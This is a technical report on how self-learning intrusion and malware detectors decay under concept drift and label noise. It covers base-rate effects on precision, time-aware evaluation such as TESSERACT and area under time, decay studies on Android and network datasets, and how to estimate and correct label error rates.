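# Concept drift, label noise and confidence calibration in self-learning intrusion detectors

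## What a self-learning detector does and how it can go wrong

An intrusion detector is software that watches a computer system's network traffic, files and account logins for signs of attack. Signature detection, one of two old strategies, compares activity with descriptions of attacks written in advance, so it catches known attacks quickly but tends to miss new ones. The other, anomaly detection, treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted that the early anomaly detectors were all "self-learning", meaning that they learned for themselves what normal behaviour was. He also noted that this lets an attacker teach such a system to treat an attack as normal.

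In this report, a self-learning detector is a learned attack detector that its operators, or an automatic process, keep updating from newly observed data after deployment. This is attractive because both attacks and networks change, but learned detectors have been slow to enter practical use. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the classic early statement of the problem in 2010. As *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) recounts it, researchers had published a great deal on learned anomaly detection, but operators had deployed very little of it, partly because sound evaluation was so difficult. *INSOMNIA* (Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) still described learned network detectors as having yet to prove their worth. Some of the reasons are specific to networks. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) points out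 that what counts as normal depends on the local traffic, and that a classifier can only recognise the classes in its training data, which will never contain every kind of attack.

### From a packet to an alert, and back

A detector judges items called events. For Kitsune, a network detector light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, each event is a single packet. One program captures the packet and another extracts its arrival time, size and addresses. These details are little help in telling whether the packet is part of an attack. A request to open a connection may come from an ordinary visitor to a server, or it may be one of millions of similar requests meant to overwhelm it. Kitsune therefore computes 23 statistics on the sizes, rates and delays of recent packets from the same sender and between the same two parties, over each of five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. The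 resulting 115 numbers are the packet's features.

Kitsune then splits the features into small groups and feeds each group to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reproduces normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so its error indicates how unusual the traffic is. A final autoencoder combines these errors into a single score. Kitsune records the highest score during training, then logs an alert whenever a later score reaches that maximum multiplied by a sensitivity factor chosen by the operator. A classifier trained on labelled attacks would compute its score differently, but the order of steps (features, score, threshold) would be the same.

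Kitsune only raises alerts, but other systems also act on what they detect. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) describes how some production security scanners quarantine any file whose risk exceeds a preset threshold and hold it until an analyst has examined it. A network detector can likewise drop a connection or isolate a machine. The detector dismisses events below the threshold, and usually no human examines them.

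A self-learning detector retrains on events that have been investigated. An analyst investigates an alert, or a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious files) shows what a file does. The verdict, attack or benign, becomes the event's label. The labelled event joins the training data, and a new model trained on that data replaces the old one. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of malware detectors, describes long queues for sandboxes and an even worse shortage of analysts, so labels arrive slowly and the old model stays in use while they are pending.

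The last step of the loop, replacing the model, is easy to overlook. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues call the model in service the incumbent and the retrained model the challenger. They argue that a statistical alarm may establish that traffic has changed without establishing that this particular challenger would do better than the incumbent. Replacing the model is a security decision in its own right, because the chosen model will classify every later attack. Kitsune does not reach this step on its own. It learns for a period that the user sets and then freezes, so it becomes a self-learning detector only if somebody restarts the learning.

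### Four ways of updating

The four common ways of closing the loop differ mainly in where the labels come from.

The oldest method is scheduled retraining on human labels. Analysts label recent events, and the operator trains a new model on them every month or quarter, whether or not anything has changed. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, object that this takes too much labelling work for security teams and that nobody knows the right interval. A late update leaves the detector open to new threats or overwhelms its users with false alarms.

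Active learning uses analysts' time more selectively by choosing which events they label. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the events the model classifies with the least confidence, those it scores near 50% for either class. Some systems send analysts every event above a certain uncertainty, while others send a fixed number. In their work on Android malware, Herzog and colleagues test limits of 50 to 400 apps a month. Alam and colleagues cite malware research that cut labelling costs by up to a factor of eight. But an attack that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence will not be selected for labelling.

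With pseudo-labels, no human labels the new events. The model predicts a class for each event, and if the probability it gives to that class reaches some threshold, say 0.95, the prediction is added to the training data as though it were a verified label. Events below the threshold stay unlabelled. Alam and colleagues show why this can work with a toy example in which two-dimensional data rotate slowly. By the end, the original model misclassifies most points, whereas a model that retrains on its own predictions at each stage follows the rotation and still separates the classes. But when later researchers tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector built on pseudo-labels, with a realistic ratio of benign apps to malware, its performance dropped suddenly and severely because the model was learning from its own mistakes. They called this effect self-poisoning. For network traffic, Andresini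 and colleagues combine active learning, to speed up the updates, with estimated labels, to reduce the labelling.

The fourth way is to keep relearning what is normal. Detectors of this type train only on benign data, so they go out of date when benign behaviour changes, not when new kinds of attack appear. Han and colleagues list new patches, devices and protocols among the causes of such changes. Relearning still needs some labels, because the detector registers both new kinds of benign traffic and real intrusions as departures from the old pattern. Han and colleagues therefore have analysts check a small, carefully chosen set of new events before the model learns from them. Without that check, the detector can learn to treat whatever an intruder does during relearning as normal, which is Axelsson's old worry.

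### What the error rates mean

Take a network detector that judges 100,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is then 0.1%. Suppose the detector's recall, the share of attacks that it flags, is 95%, and its false-positive rate, the share of benign events that it flags, is 0.1%. Both figures sound excellent. A day's work looks like this:

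| | Attacks | Benign events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 100 | about 195 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 99,800 | about 99,805 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged events that are attacks, is 95 out of about 195, or 49%, so more than half the alarms are false. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.64. Accuracy is useless here. The detector is right 99.9% of the time, with about 105 errors a day, but a detector that never flagged anything would make only 100 errors and score slightly higher. For this reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events.

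The low precision comes from the base rate, and this is Axelsson's argument. By Bayes' theorem, with base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

When b is tiny, (1 − b) is nearly 1, and even a small F can outweigh everything else in the formula. Axelsson imagined a site that each day produced 1,000,000 audit records and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. Lowering recall to 70% still leaves precision at 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

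His site is similar to the running example. Grouped in tens, its records make 100,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 again produces about 100 false alarms, but it has only two attacks, compared with 100 in the running example. In both cases, cutting the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. In the running example, perfect recall would raise precision from 49% to 50%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to about 90%.

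Axelsson found no experiments in intrusion detection on how many false alarms people will tolerate, so he drew on research into control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. From that research, he judged that most operators would lose all faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Because the evidence comes from other settings, this is only a plausible guess about security staff.

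Precision can also make a detector look better than it is. The formula gives the same detector a precision of 99.9% when half of the test data are attacks. Arp and colleagues warn about this inflation. A precision figure means little unless it is reported with the base rate of attacks in the test data.

### Drift and wrong labels

So far we have treated the rates as constant, but they change once the detector is in use. The cause is usually called concept drift. Here x is an event's features and y is its true class. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) formally defines three types of change, using definitions from Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012).

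- **In the inputs (covariate shift).** P(x) changes, while P(y|x), the probability that an event with given features is an attack, stays the same. A company adopts a new video-call system, say, and its network fills with harmless flows that the detector has rarely met.
- **In the base rate (prior probability shift, or label shift).** P(y) changes, while attacks and benign events each look as they did before. If attacks in the running example drop from 100 to 10 a day, recall and false-positive rate stay where they were and precision falls from 49% to about 9%.
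- **In the relation between inputs and labels (concept shift).** P(y|x) changes, so the same features come to mean something else. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, give the example of a new malware family that, in the features the detector records, looks identical to benign apps.

Strictly, concept drift is only a change in P(y|x). Security researchers use the term for all three kinds of change because, as Barbero and colleagues explain, it can be extremely difficult in practice to tell how much of the error each kind has caused. For instance, the attacks in the base-rate example behaved just as before, yet the chance that a flagged event was an attack fell from 49% to 9%, so P(y|x) changed along with the base rate.

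Papers disagree about how to classify even the textbook cases of drift. *Transcending TRANSCEND* uses a new malware family to illustrate a change in P(y|x), whereas *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that the sources of drift in malware, including new families, affect only the inputs. Alam and colleagues class updates to benign software as input drift and the evolution of malware mainly as a change in P(y|x). They tried to measure both kinds in two collections of Android apps, using approximate distances between datasets, and found that both grew over the first year of testing. Han and colleagues set input drift aside because, they say, it does not hurt performance. That is true only if the model already classifies correctly the events that become more common.

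Using "concept drift" broadly is sensible as long as nobody expects one remedy to fit every case. A new threshold may be enough after a change in the base rate, but if the features cannot distinguish malware from benign apps, the detector needs other features. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) classifies drift by timing as abrupt, gradual or recurring, and rates abrupt drift the easiest to detect. Testers have to train on older data and test on newer data to see any of these types.

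Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the data used to train or test a detector, is a separate problem that can look much the same from outside. Arp and colleagues observe that reliable labels for network attacks and malware are typically unavailable, so researchers rely on outside sources such as VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products and is not always consistent. Labels can also change over time as opinion on a file settles. The base-rate arithmetic applies to labels too. If labelers in the running example wrongly mark one benign event in a thousand as an attack, they add about 100 false attacks a day to the training data, as many as there are real ones.

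### Score, probability and confidence

A detector's score is not necessarily a probability. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80 of every 100 events that a well-calibrated detector assigns an attack probability of 0.8 should turn out to be attacks. Han and colleagues found the raw outputs of security anomaly detectors badly calibrated. Scores of 0.99 for one event and 0.92 for another showed only which event the model rated as more normal, not how likely either was to be normal. In the running example, a well-calibrated detector would give its flagged events an average attack probability of 0.49, even if their raw scores were close to 1.

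Confidence is the probability a detector assigns to its predicted class being correct. For an event classed as an attack, this equals the attack probability, and for an event classed as benign, it is one minus the attack probability. The difference between confidence and attack probability matters when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of events are attacks, a detector that classes an event as benign with 98% confidence has given it a 2% chance of being an attack, twenty times the base rate. Confidence can also be useful for error ranking, which means it is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. A detector can rank errors this way without being calibrated.

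All this matters more once a detector is allowed to act without human approval. In a laboratory every event has a label, but after deployment labels are scarce and late, and Herzog and colleagues point out that the model's own confidence is then the only signal available for judging a decision. Confidence determines whether the detector acts or abstains, which means referring the event to a human. Under active learning it also determines which events analysts label, and under pseudo-labelling which predictions become training data. If the detector confidently classifies an attack as benign, the attack gets through, no analyst sees it, and the next model may learn it as an example of harmless traffic. False positives also do more harm. While the detector in the running example only raises alerts, analysts waste about 100 investigations a day on false positives. If it is allowed to cut connections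 itself, it cuts about 100 legitimate ones a day before anyone has checked them.

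## Testing how fast a detector decays

The running example's recall of 95% and false-positive rate of 0.1% were measured on a particular day. Both can worsen even if the model stays the same, and a team that lets the detector cut connections needs to know how quickly. The usual laboratory test, k-fold cross-validation, doesn't measure this. Testers shuffle all their data, divide them into, for example, ten parts, and test each part with a model trained on the other nine. Shuffling mixes data from different years, so the model learns from events that happened after the ones it has to classify. This matters a great deal for malware, which comes in families of closely related programs. A shuffled training set probably contains a relative of almost every malicious program in the test set, whereas a detector in service also faces families that first appeared after it was trained.

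### Train on the past, test on the future

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out a remedy. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, trained classifiers on the first year and tested them on each of the following 24 months. Their tests obey three constraints:

- Every training item is older than every test item.
- Within each test month, the benign and malicious items come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. If all the malware predates some Android function, for instance, any app that uses the function must be benign.
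- The test data contain the share of malware that the detector will meet in use. For Android, estimates ran from 6% to 18.8%, and they settled on 10%. Testers may still choose a different share for the training data.

They then re-examined two well-known classifiers. Drebin checks which of a long list of features, such as web addresses and system functions, an app contains. MaMaDroid models which functions call which others, and its published F1 had reached 0.99. The F1 scores depended heavily on the design of the test:

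| Order of the data | Malware in training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Past to future | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Past to future | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's 0.99 came from a shuffled test in which 86% of the apps were malware, conditions close to those in the first row. The third row is misleading because it shows hardly any decay even though the data were split by date. When 90% of the test apps are malware, a program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, so its F1 is 0.95. Drebin's F1 of 0.94 is no better. Splitting the data by date is therefore not enough if the share of malware is unrealistic.

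These scores do not apply to networks, where attacks are usually much rarer than one event in ten, but the constraints do. Pendlebury and colleagues tested the constraints only on Android apps, however, and wanted experiments in other fields before anyone drew conclusions about those fields.

To test a network detector, an evaluator would sort the events by the time the sensor recorded them and discard impossible dates. They would train the detector on the oldest stretch and use only that stretch to choose the features, settings and alarm threshold. Pendlebury and colleagues, for example, trained on eight months of their first year and kept four for such choices. The evaluator would then freeze the model and score it on each later month separately, reporting recall, false-positive rate and precision as well as F1.

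Each month needs enough attacks to measure recall reliably, however many events it contains. *TESSERACT* suggests a rule of thumb of at least 1,000 apps per period, of which about 100 would be malware, but 1,000 events from the running example would contain only one attack. Even with 100 attacks, a measured recall of 70% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. A full month of the running example has some 3,000 attacks, which reduces the uncertainty to less than two points, or somewhat more if many of them belong to one campaign and the detector catches or misses them together. A team that cannot store three million events a month can keep all the attacks and a random sample of the benign events. This sampling does not bias recall or the false-positive rate, and Bayes' theorem then gives the precision at the real base rate.

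A self-learning detector needs a second run with its updates switched on, in which each update uses only the labels that would have arrived by then. The frozen run measures how fast the detector goes out of date, and comparing the two runs shows how much of the loss the updates recover. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month with correct labels for every new app, its score over the two years rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Hardly any team could label that many apps, so 0.82 is closer to an upper limit than to the score a team should expect.

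### Area under time

A curve of 24 monthly scores is awkward to compare with another curve, so Pendlebury and colleagues condensed it into one number, the area under time (AUT). For a score f, such as F1, measured in N successive periods:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

The area under time averages a detector's scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. A detector that was perfect throughout would score 1. If a detector's F1 over four months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, the neighbouring pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the area under time is 0.70.

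A second detector that scores 0.70 every month has the same area, but a team that retrains every two months should prefer the first, while a team that retrains once a year should be very wary of it. The area also hides early differences between real classifiers. Over 24 months, a neural network using Drebin's features had an area of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, but Drebin was ahead of the neural network for the first few months. The report should therefore include the whole curve, with the area as a summary.

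The area for F1 also doesn't show which kind of error has grown. Over the two years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised only 965 false alarms, so its problem was mostly low recall. Pendlebury and colleagues found that putting more malware into the training data could help. With 50% malware instead of 10%, MaMaDroid's area rose from 0.32 to 0.53 and its missed malware fell from 5,689 apps to 2,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. That may be acceptable on Android, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a fifteenfold rise in false alarms would overwhelm the analysts.

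### Where the decay comes from

Detectors decay because attackers change their methods, benign software and services change, and features appear and disappear. New attack behaviour mostly lowers recall, while unfamiliar benign activity mostly raises the false-positive rate.

Suppose that after some months in service the running example's recall has fallen to 70% and its false-positive rate has risen to 0.3%. With the same 100 attacks among 100,000 daily events, the detector now misses 30 attacks a day instead of five. About 300 of its 370 daily alarms are false, so precision has dropped from 49% to 19%. The fall in recall alone would have lowered precision to 41%, and the rise in false positives alone would have lowered it to 24%. Accuracy has barely moved, from 99.9% to 99.7%. If the detector is allowed to cut connections by itself, it now cuts about 300 legitimate ones a day.

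In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues investigated which cause was at work in Android malware. They trained a classifier on six months of apps from a collection covering 2014 to 2018. For each later month, they trained a second classifier on the same data plus half of that month's apps, and compared the two on the other half. Where the second did much better, the month contained something the original had never learned. A third classifier, trained on the original data plus only the malware from the extra half, did almost as well as the second, so changes in benign apps had contributed little.

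Two malware families accounted for most of the drop. One, Dnotua, was absent from the first six months and then arrived in large numbers. Classifiers trained on any one of the other four families in the study caught at most about 1% of its samples. The other, Airpush, was in the training data from the start but changed. A classifier trained on early Airpush samples caught only 51% of the later ones, and the most important features for recognising the family had largely changed by then. By contrast, a classifier trained on early samples of a family called Revmob caught every later one, because the same web addresses continued to identify it.

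This diagnosis is only possible after the fact, because it needs labels from the months being tested. It also covers only the five largest of 177 families and one simple linear classifier. Chow and colleagues add that such a surge may partly reflect how the apps were collected. Still, the diagnosis shows that "malware evolves" can be too vague an explanation. Much of this detector's decay came from one new family, and an operator who spotted it could have asked for labels for that family first.

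The finding that benign software hardly matters is the least likely to carry over to networks, since changes in normal activity were the problem Han and colleagues set out to solve.

A detector that is retrained regularly may not need new features. New malware brings new library names, web addresses and function calls, and some designers have assumed that a detector must keep adding these to its feature list. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is It Overkill?*, using Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They retrained one detector every month on the previous three months of data, always with the same 20,000 features, chosen in early 2015. They retrained a second on the same schedule but chose new features each time. The two performed almost identically for nearly seven years, and in the later years the one with the old features was slightly ahead. A third detector, which they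 never retrained, decayed.

The model had become outdated mainly in its knowledge of how the existing features were distributed among malware and benign apps, and retraining corrected that. Meanwhile, the number of distinct features ever seen in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021 only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any current app, but these were evidently enough. A similar experiment on Windows files from 2017 and 2018 gave the same result.

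This result has two limits. First, the detectors retrained on plentiful, correct labels. When Chen and colleagues instead used a system that learned from its own predictions, refreshing the features did help. Second, the result concerns lists of names found inside programs. Many network detectors use features that exist for any traffic, such as Kitsune's packet statistics. These features cannot vanish in the same way, though their usual values can shift. None of these studies measured decay caused by AI-generated malware or AI-run attacks.

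### Decay on networks

There is less evidence from networks, and the design of each study matters more. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on July data from UGR'16 and tested it on August data. UGR'16 is a collection of traffic records from a Spanish internet provider that combines real traffic with attack scenarios. The neural network's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.687. A model based on decision trees scored 0.74 on the August data.

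The same neural network scored 0.93 when it trained on August's own data, so August was not simply a harder month, and the one-month gap made a large difference. But one pair of months gives only one point on the decay curve, so it cannot show whether September would have been worse or whether July was unusual. The experiment also used subsamples of 100,000 records. F1 depends on the share of attacks in those subsamples, so 0.687 does not predict the score on a network with one attack per thousand events.

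A much longer record comes from Kyoto University, where researchers captured network traffic daily for about ten years. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) trained their detector, NetSight, on traffic from 2007, updated it once with data from 2011, and tested it on the years 2011 to 2014. Its F1 scores look high for the first three test years, at 0.963, 0.954 and 0.961.

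They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign events correctly left unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. By 2014, NetSight and all the methods they compared it with, including one retrained fully on the old and new data together, scored between 0.49 and 0.50, so none did better than chance at telling attacks from benign events. This failure was hard to see in F1 because about 86% of that year's test events were attacks, and a program that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.92 on such data. The same problem appears in the Android table, though here the data is real traffic.

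The Kyoto result is the strongest sign here that a network detector can fail completely over a few years. The tests are a year apart, so they don't show exactly how quickly the detector failed. They also don't show why, and Mousavipour and colleagues note that the dataset's creators never explained the shifts in it. The study is from 2025, but its newest Kyoto traffic is from 2014.

### What a five-day benchmark leaves out

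Mousavipour and colleagues complain that much of the literature on adapting to drift relies on datasets that cover only a few hours to a few weeks. CICIDS2017, a popular choice, contains five days of staged traffic from a small test network with four attacking machines and ten victims.

Researchers still use CICIDS2017, which covers a single working week, to make claims about ageing. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns readable rules for benign traffic, and concludes that it remains effective over "long-term deployment". After one day of benign training traffic, the detector reached an F1 of 0.976 on the week's attacks, while two rivals trained on labelled attacks reached only 0.79 and 0.63 after two days. The comparison is useful, but the gap probably has more to do with attack types missing from the rivals' training data than with age. A software upgrade,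 a change of season or an attacker who has learned to avoid the detector is unlikely to appear within one working week, and five days are too few to show whether one bad day is the start of a decline. Besides having wrong labels, the data are about 30% attacks.

Two short benchmarks from different networks can't be joined into a long one to measure decay. When Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on CICIDS2017 and tested it on the 2018 successor, its F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.61. This drop is not clear evidence of a year's decay, because the 2018 data come from a different and far larger network, partly in the cloud, with over 400 victim machines. The score was just as poor, at 0.58, when they trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data.

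When Pendlebury and colleagues tested the Android malware detector Drebin, it scored 0.76 on older malware and 0.58 on newer malware, so with real ageing one would expect a detector to do better on past data than on future data. The CIC detector did equally badly in both directions, which suggests that the change of network caused most of the drop in performance. This matters to anyone who plans to buy a detector trained on another network, but it doesn't measure how fast a detector decays.

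Mousavipour and colleagues made a similar attempt with CICIDS2017 and a 2019 collection of denial-of-service attacks. The later dataset had so little benign traffic that they generated more, which left 98% of its benign events synthetic. A false-positive rate measured on those events is very weak evidence of how real users' behaviour has changed.

### Why some detectors barely decay

Detectors decay more severely in some domains than in others. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the original *TESSERACT* study under the same title, covering 259,230 Android apps over five years and adding case studies on malicious Windows and PDF files. They describe concept drift in those two areas as "less pronounced". Herzog and colleagues likewise found that decay differs from one dataset to another.

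One explanation is the mix of attacks. If a few malware families dominate a dataset, as in the study by Chow and colleagues, the detector's measured decay depends on whether a family like Dnotua appears. A dataset full of families like Revmob would make almost any detector look durable.

The way a dataset was assembled can also affect how fast a detector appears to decay. In the Windows experiment by Chen and colleagues, the F1 of the detector that never retrained dropped by 17% at the start of 2018 and stayed at the lower level, rather than declining gradually. The 2018 portion of the dataset was deliberately built to include malware that was harder to detect, so at least part of the drop came from that choice.

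The detector's features also matter. Drebin and MaMaDroid were tested on the same apps over the same 24 months, and the area under Drebin's performance curve was nearly twice that under MaMaDroid's. Pendlebury and colleagues suspect that the relations between function calls that MaMaDroid relies on went out of date quickly, but they did not test this.

Finally, the size of a change in the data does not determine how many errors it causes. Gupta and colleagues measured how far each class of traffic had moved between the 2017 and 2018 benchmarks. Password guessing against file-transfer (FTP) servers had moved the least, yet the old model's F1 for it was zero. Password guessing against remote-login (SSH) servers had moved more than three times as far, but the model still scored 0.90. Errors depend on whether events cross the model's boundary between attack and benign traffic, or between one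 attack and another, and a measure of distance alone does not show this.

None of these studies varies the attacks, the collection method and the detector one at a time, so they can't show how much each contributes to the decay. They do show that detectors don't all stay accurate for the same length of time, so a team deciding how often to update its detector has to run the month-by-month test on its own traffic, with the model it uses.

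## Finding and limiting label errors

The tests in the previous section treated the labels as correct, but a security team's labels come from antivirus products, rules and hurried analysts, and sometimes nobody supplies them. Wrong labels do harm twice because the team uses them both to train the next model and to test it.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers usually label files using the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, counting a file as malware if the number of engines that flag it as malicious exceeds a threshold. The engines' verdicts change as vendors update their products. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a re-scan of the Android malware published with Drebin in which about 19% of the family names differed from the original ones. The verdicts are also not independent. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) recorded the daily verdicts of 65 engines on more than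 14,000 files for a year and found some groups of engines so strongly correlated that they should not be counted separately.

To measure how often the votes are wrong, Bai and colleagues collected 276 technical reports in which experts had identified the families of specific malware samples, and obtained 8,172 of those samples from 187 families. They compared the experts' family names with those from Kaspersky's engine and from AVClass2 and ClarAVy, two programs that combine the verdicts of many engines. Of the samples that each source named, Kaspersky conflicted with the experts on 55%, AVClass2 on 43% and ClarAVy on 37%. Agreement between the two programs did little to rule out errors, since they gave the same wrong name to 25% of the 7,243 samples that both named. For example, both often labelled Godfather, a banking trojan, as Cerberus, the older trojan it grew out of.

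These errors are in the family name. Mistaking malware for a benign app was far rarer. AVClass2 and ClarAVy each found no malicious verdict for only 37 of the 8,172 samples (0.45%), and Kaspersky alone gave none for 3.1%. The high error rates for family names therefore don't carry over to a detector that only separates attacks from benign events. But experts had already written about the malware in these samples, so vendors had had a chance to study it, and the engines probably miss a larger share of new malware.

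Network flows have no equivalent of VirusTotal, but researchers who stage attacks on a test network know when each attack ran and from which machines. They can therefore use a rule that labels all traffic between certain addresses during a certain period as an attack. CICIDS2017, the five-day benchmark from the previous section, was labelled this way. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) went back to the recorded packets and found several kinds of error. The program that assembled packets into flows had split some connections in two, so a harmless leftover could be labelled as a separate attack. Other flows were labelled as attacks although the attempt had failed and delivered nothing malicious. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

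CICIDS2017 remains popular even for research on wrong labels. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier network studies of the problem, three of which used CICIDS2017. Unless those three started from a corrected version, some of the labels they treated as clean were already wrong.

In a working security team, analysts supply the most important labels. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical analyst's capacity at about 80 samples a day. The detector in the running example raises about 195 alerts a day, enough to occupy two or three analysts full time. A smaller team has to close alerts quickly, and when half of all alerts are false, it is easy to dismiss one as a false alarm. Any real attack dismissed this way becomes a training example labelled benign. Published measurements of how often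 this happens seem to be scarce, but a team can measure its own rate by having a second analyst review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict.

Most events never reach an analyst. In the running example, 99,805 events a day go unflagged, and the easiest option is to add them all to the training data as benign. Every attack that the detector missed then gets a benign label. At 95% recall, that is 5 of the day's 100 attacks. When recall falls to 70%, as it did after the decay described in the previous section, the number rises to 30, so the labels become less accurate just when retraining most depends on them.

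Labels also arrive late. Bai and colleagues measured the time between a sample's first upload to VirusTotal and the expert report that described it. Only 29% of the samples had a report within 90 days, and 28% waited more than a year. Public reports take longer than analysts' verdicts, so these delays are at the long end. But early labels tend to mark attacks as benign, because nobody has recognised those attacks yet. The newest data, which a detector needs to keep up with drift, therefore have the least reliable labels.

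### Which errors do most damage

The harm from label errors depends on their distribution as well as their number. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random, class-dependent and event-dependent errors. Security adds a fourth kind, deliberate errors.

Random errors strike every event with the same probability, as when an analyst clicks the wrong button. They do the least damage, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why: on average, they leave the ranking of models intact. Suppose a share η of all labels is flipped at random, with η below one half. A model whose true error rate is e will then disagree with the labels at a rate of

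η + (1 − 2η) × e

With 10% of labels flipped, a model with a true error rate of 1% disagrees with 10.8% of the labels, and a model with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 14%. The better model still has the lower measured error rate, but the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.2, so it takes more data to detect.

This result concerns the total number of errors, and it is less reassuring when attacks are rare. In the running example, randomly flipping 10% of the labels would leave 90 real attacks correctly labeled and mislabel about 9,990 benign events as attacks.

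Label errors are class-dependent when attacks and benign events have different chances of being mislabeled. Hasty analysts cause such errors because they dismiss real attacks as false alarms more often than they label benign events as attacks. These errors shift all of a detector's scores in a direction that can be calculated, as the next part shows.

Event-dependent errors, whose probability depends on what the event looks like, are more harmful. Every labeller may miss a new attack technique for months, or a labelling rule may be wrong about one server. The model cannot distinguish such a consistent error from a real pattern, so it learns the error. Suppose labellers mislabel 30% of attacks. If the errors are spread evenly across attack types, the detector still trains on correct examples of every type. If they instead cover every example of three out of ten equally common types, the detector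 learns that those three are harmless, and more data labelled the same way will make it more confident.

Deliberate errors, usually called poisoning, can be the most harmful because an adversary can place them where they do the most damage. Diochnos treats poisoning separately from noise and gives an example in which an adversary with a fairly modest budget causes a standard learning method to produce a catastrophically bad model. A self-learning detector is exposed to poisoning because outsiders generate some of the events it learns from. Statistical cleaning is a weak defence because it looks for labels that stand out, which a careful adversary will avoid. It is more useful to restrict who can add labels, record where each label came from, and be able to withdraw everything from a source that turns out to be bad.

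### What a model learns from wrong labels

The effect of class-dependent errors on a detector's stated probabilities follows from simple arithmetic. Take all the events that share a certain set of features, and let p be the share of them that really are attacks. Labellers mark a share r1 of attacks as benign and a share r0 of benign events as attacks. The events that end up with the label "attack" are then the real attacks that kept their label, (1 − r1)p, plus the benign events that wrongly received it, r0(1 − p). A model that fits the noisy labels perfectly, in the sense that it reproduces these frequencies exactly, learns

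learned probability = (1 − r1)p + r0(1 − p)

The learned probability can't fall below r0 or rise above 1 − r1. Suppose r1 is 30% and r0 is zero, as could happen if missed attacks go into the training data as benign. An event that is certainly an attack (p = 1) then gets a score of 0.70, so a detector set to cut a connection only when the attack probability reaches 0.90 will never cut one. The problem will be hard to notice because the detector will still rank events in the right order, and if the team checks its probabilities against labels with the same errors, 70% of the events that score 0.70 will be labeled "attack".

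Errors in the other direction matter most for events with a low attack probability. With r0 at 0.1% and r1 at zero, a certain attack still scores 1, but an event with a true attack probability of 0.1% scores about 0.2%. Typical events in the running example have this true probability, so the average estimated attack probability doubles.

If the team knows both rates, it can undo the damage by solving the formula for p:

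p = (learned probability − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

Alternatively, it can leave the scores unchanged and adjust the threshold. With r1 at 30% and r0 at zero, a true probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of 0.63.

Finding r0 takes fairly little work, because the team only has to recheck a sample of the events labelled as attacks and estimate how many are benign. Finding r1 is hard, because the mislabelled attacks are hidden among nearly 100,000 benign events a day. One way is to insert seeded attacks, which are harmless test attacks whose true label the team knows, and count how many get labelled benign. This measures r1 only for attacks that resemble the seeded ones.

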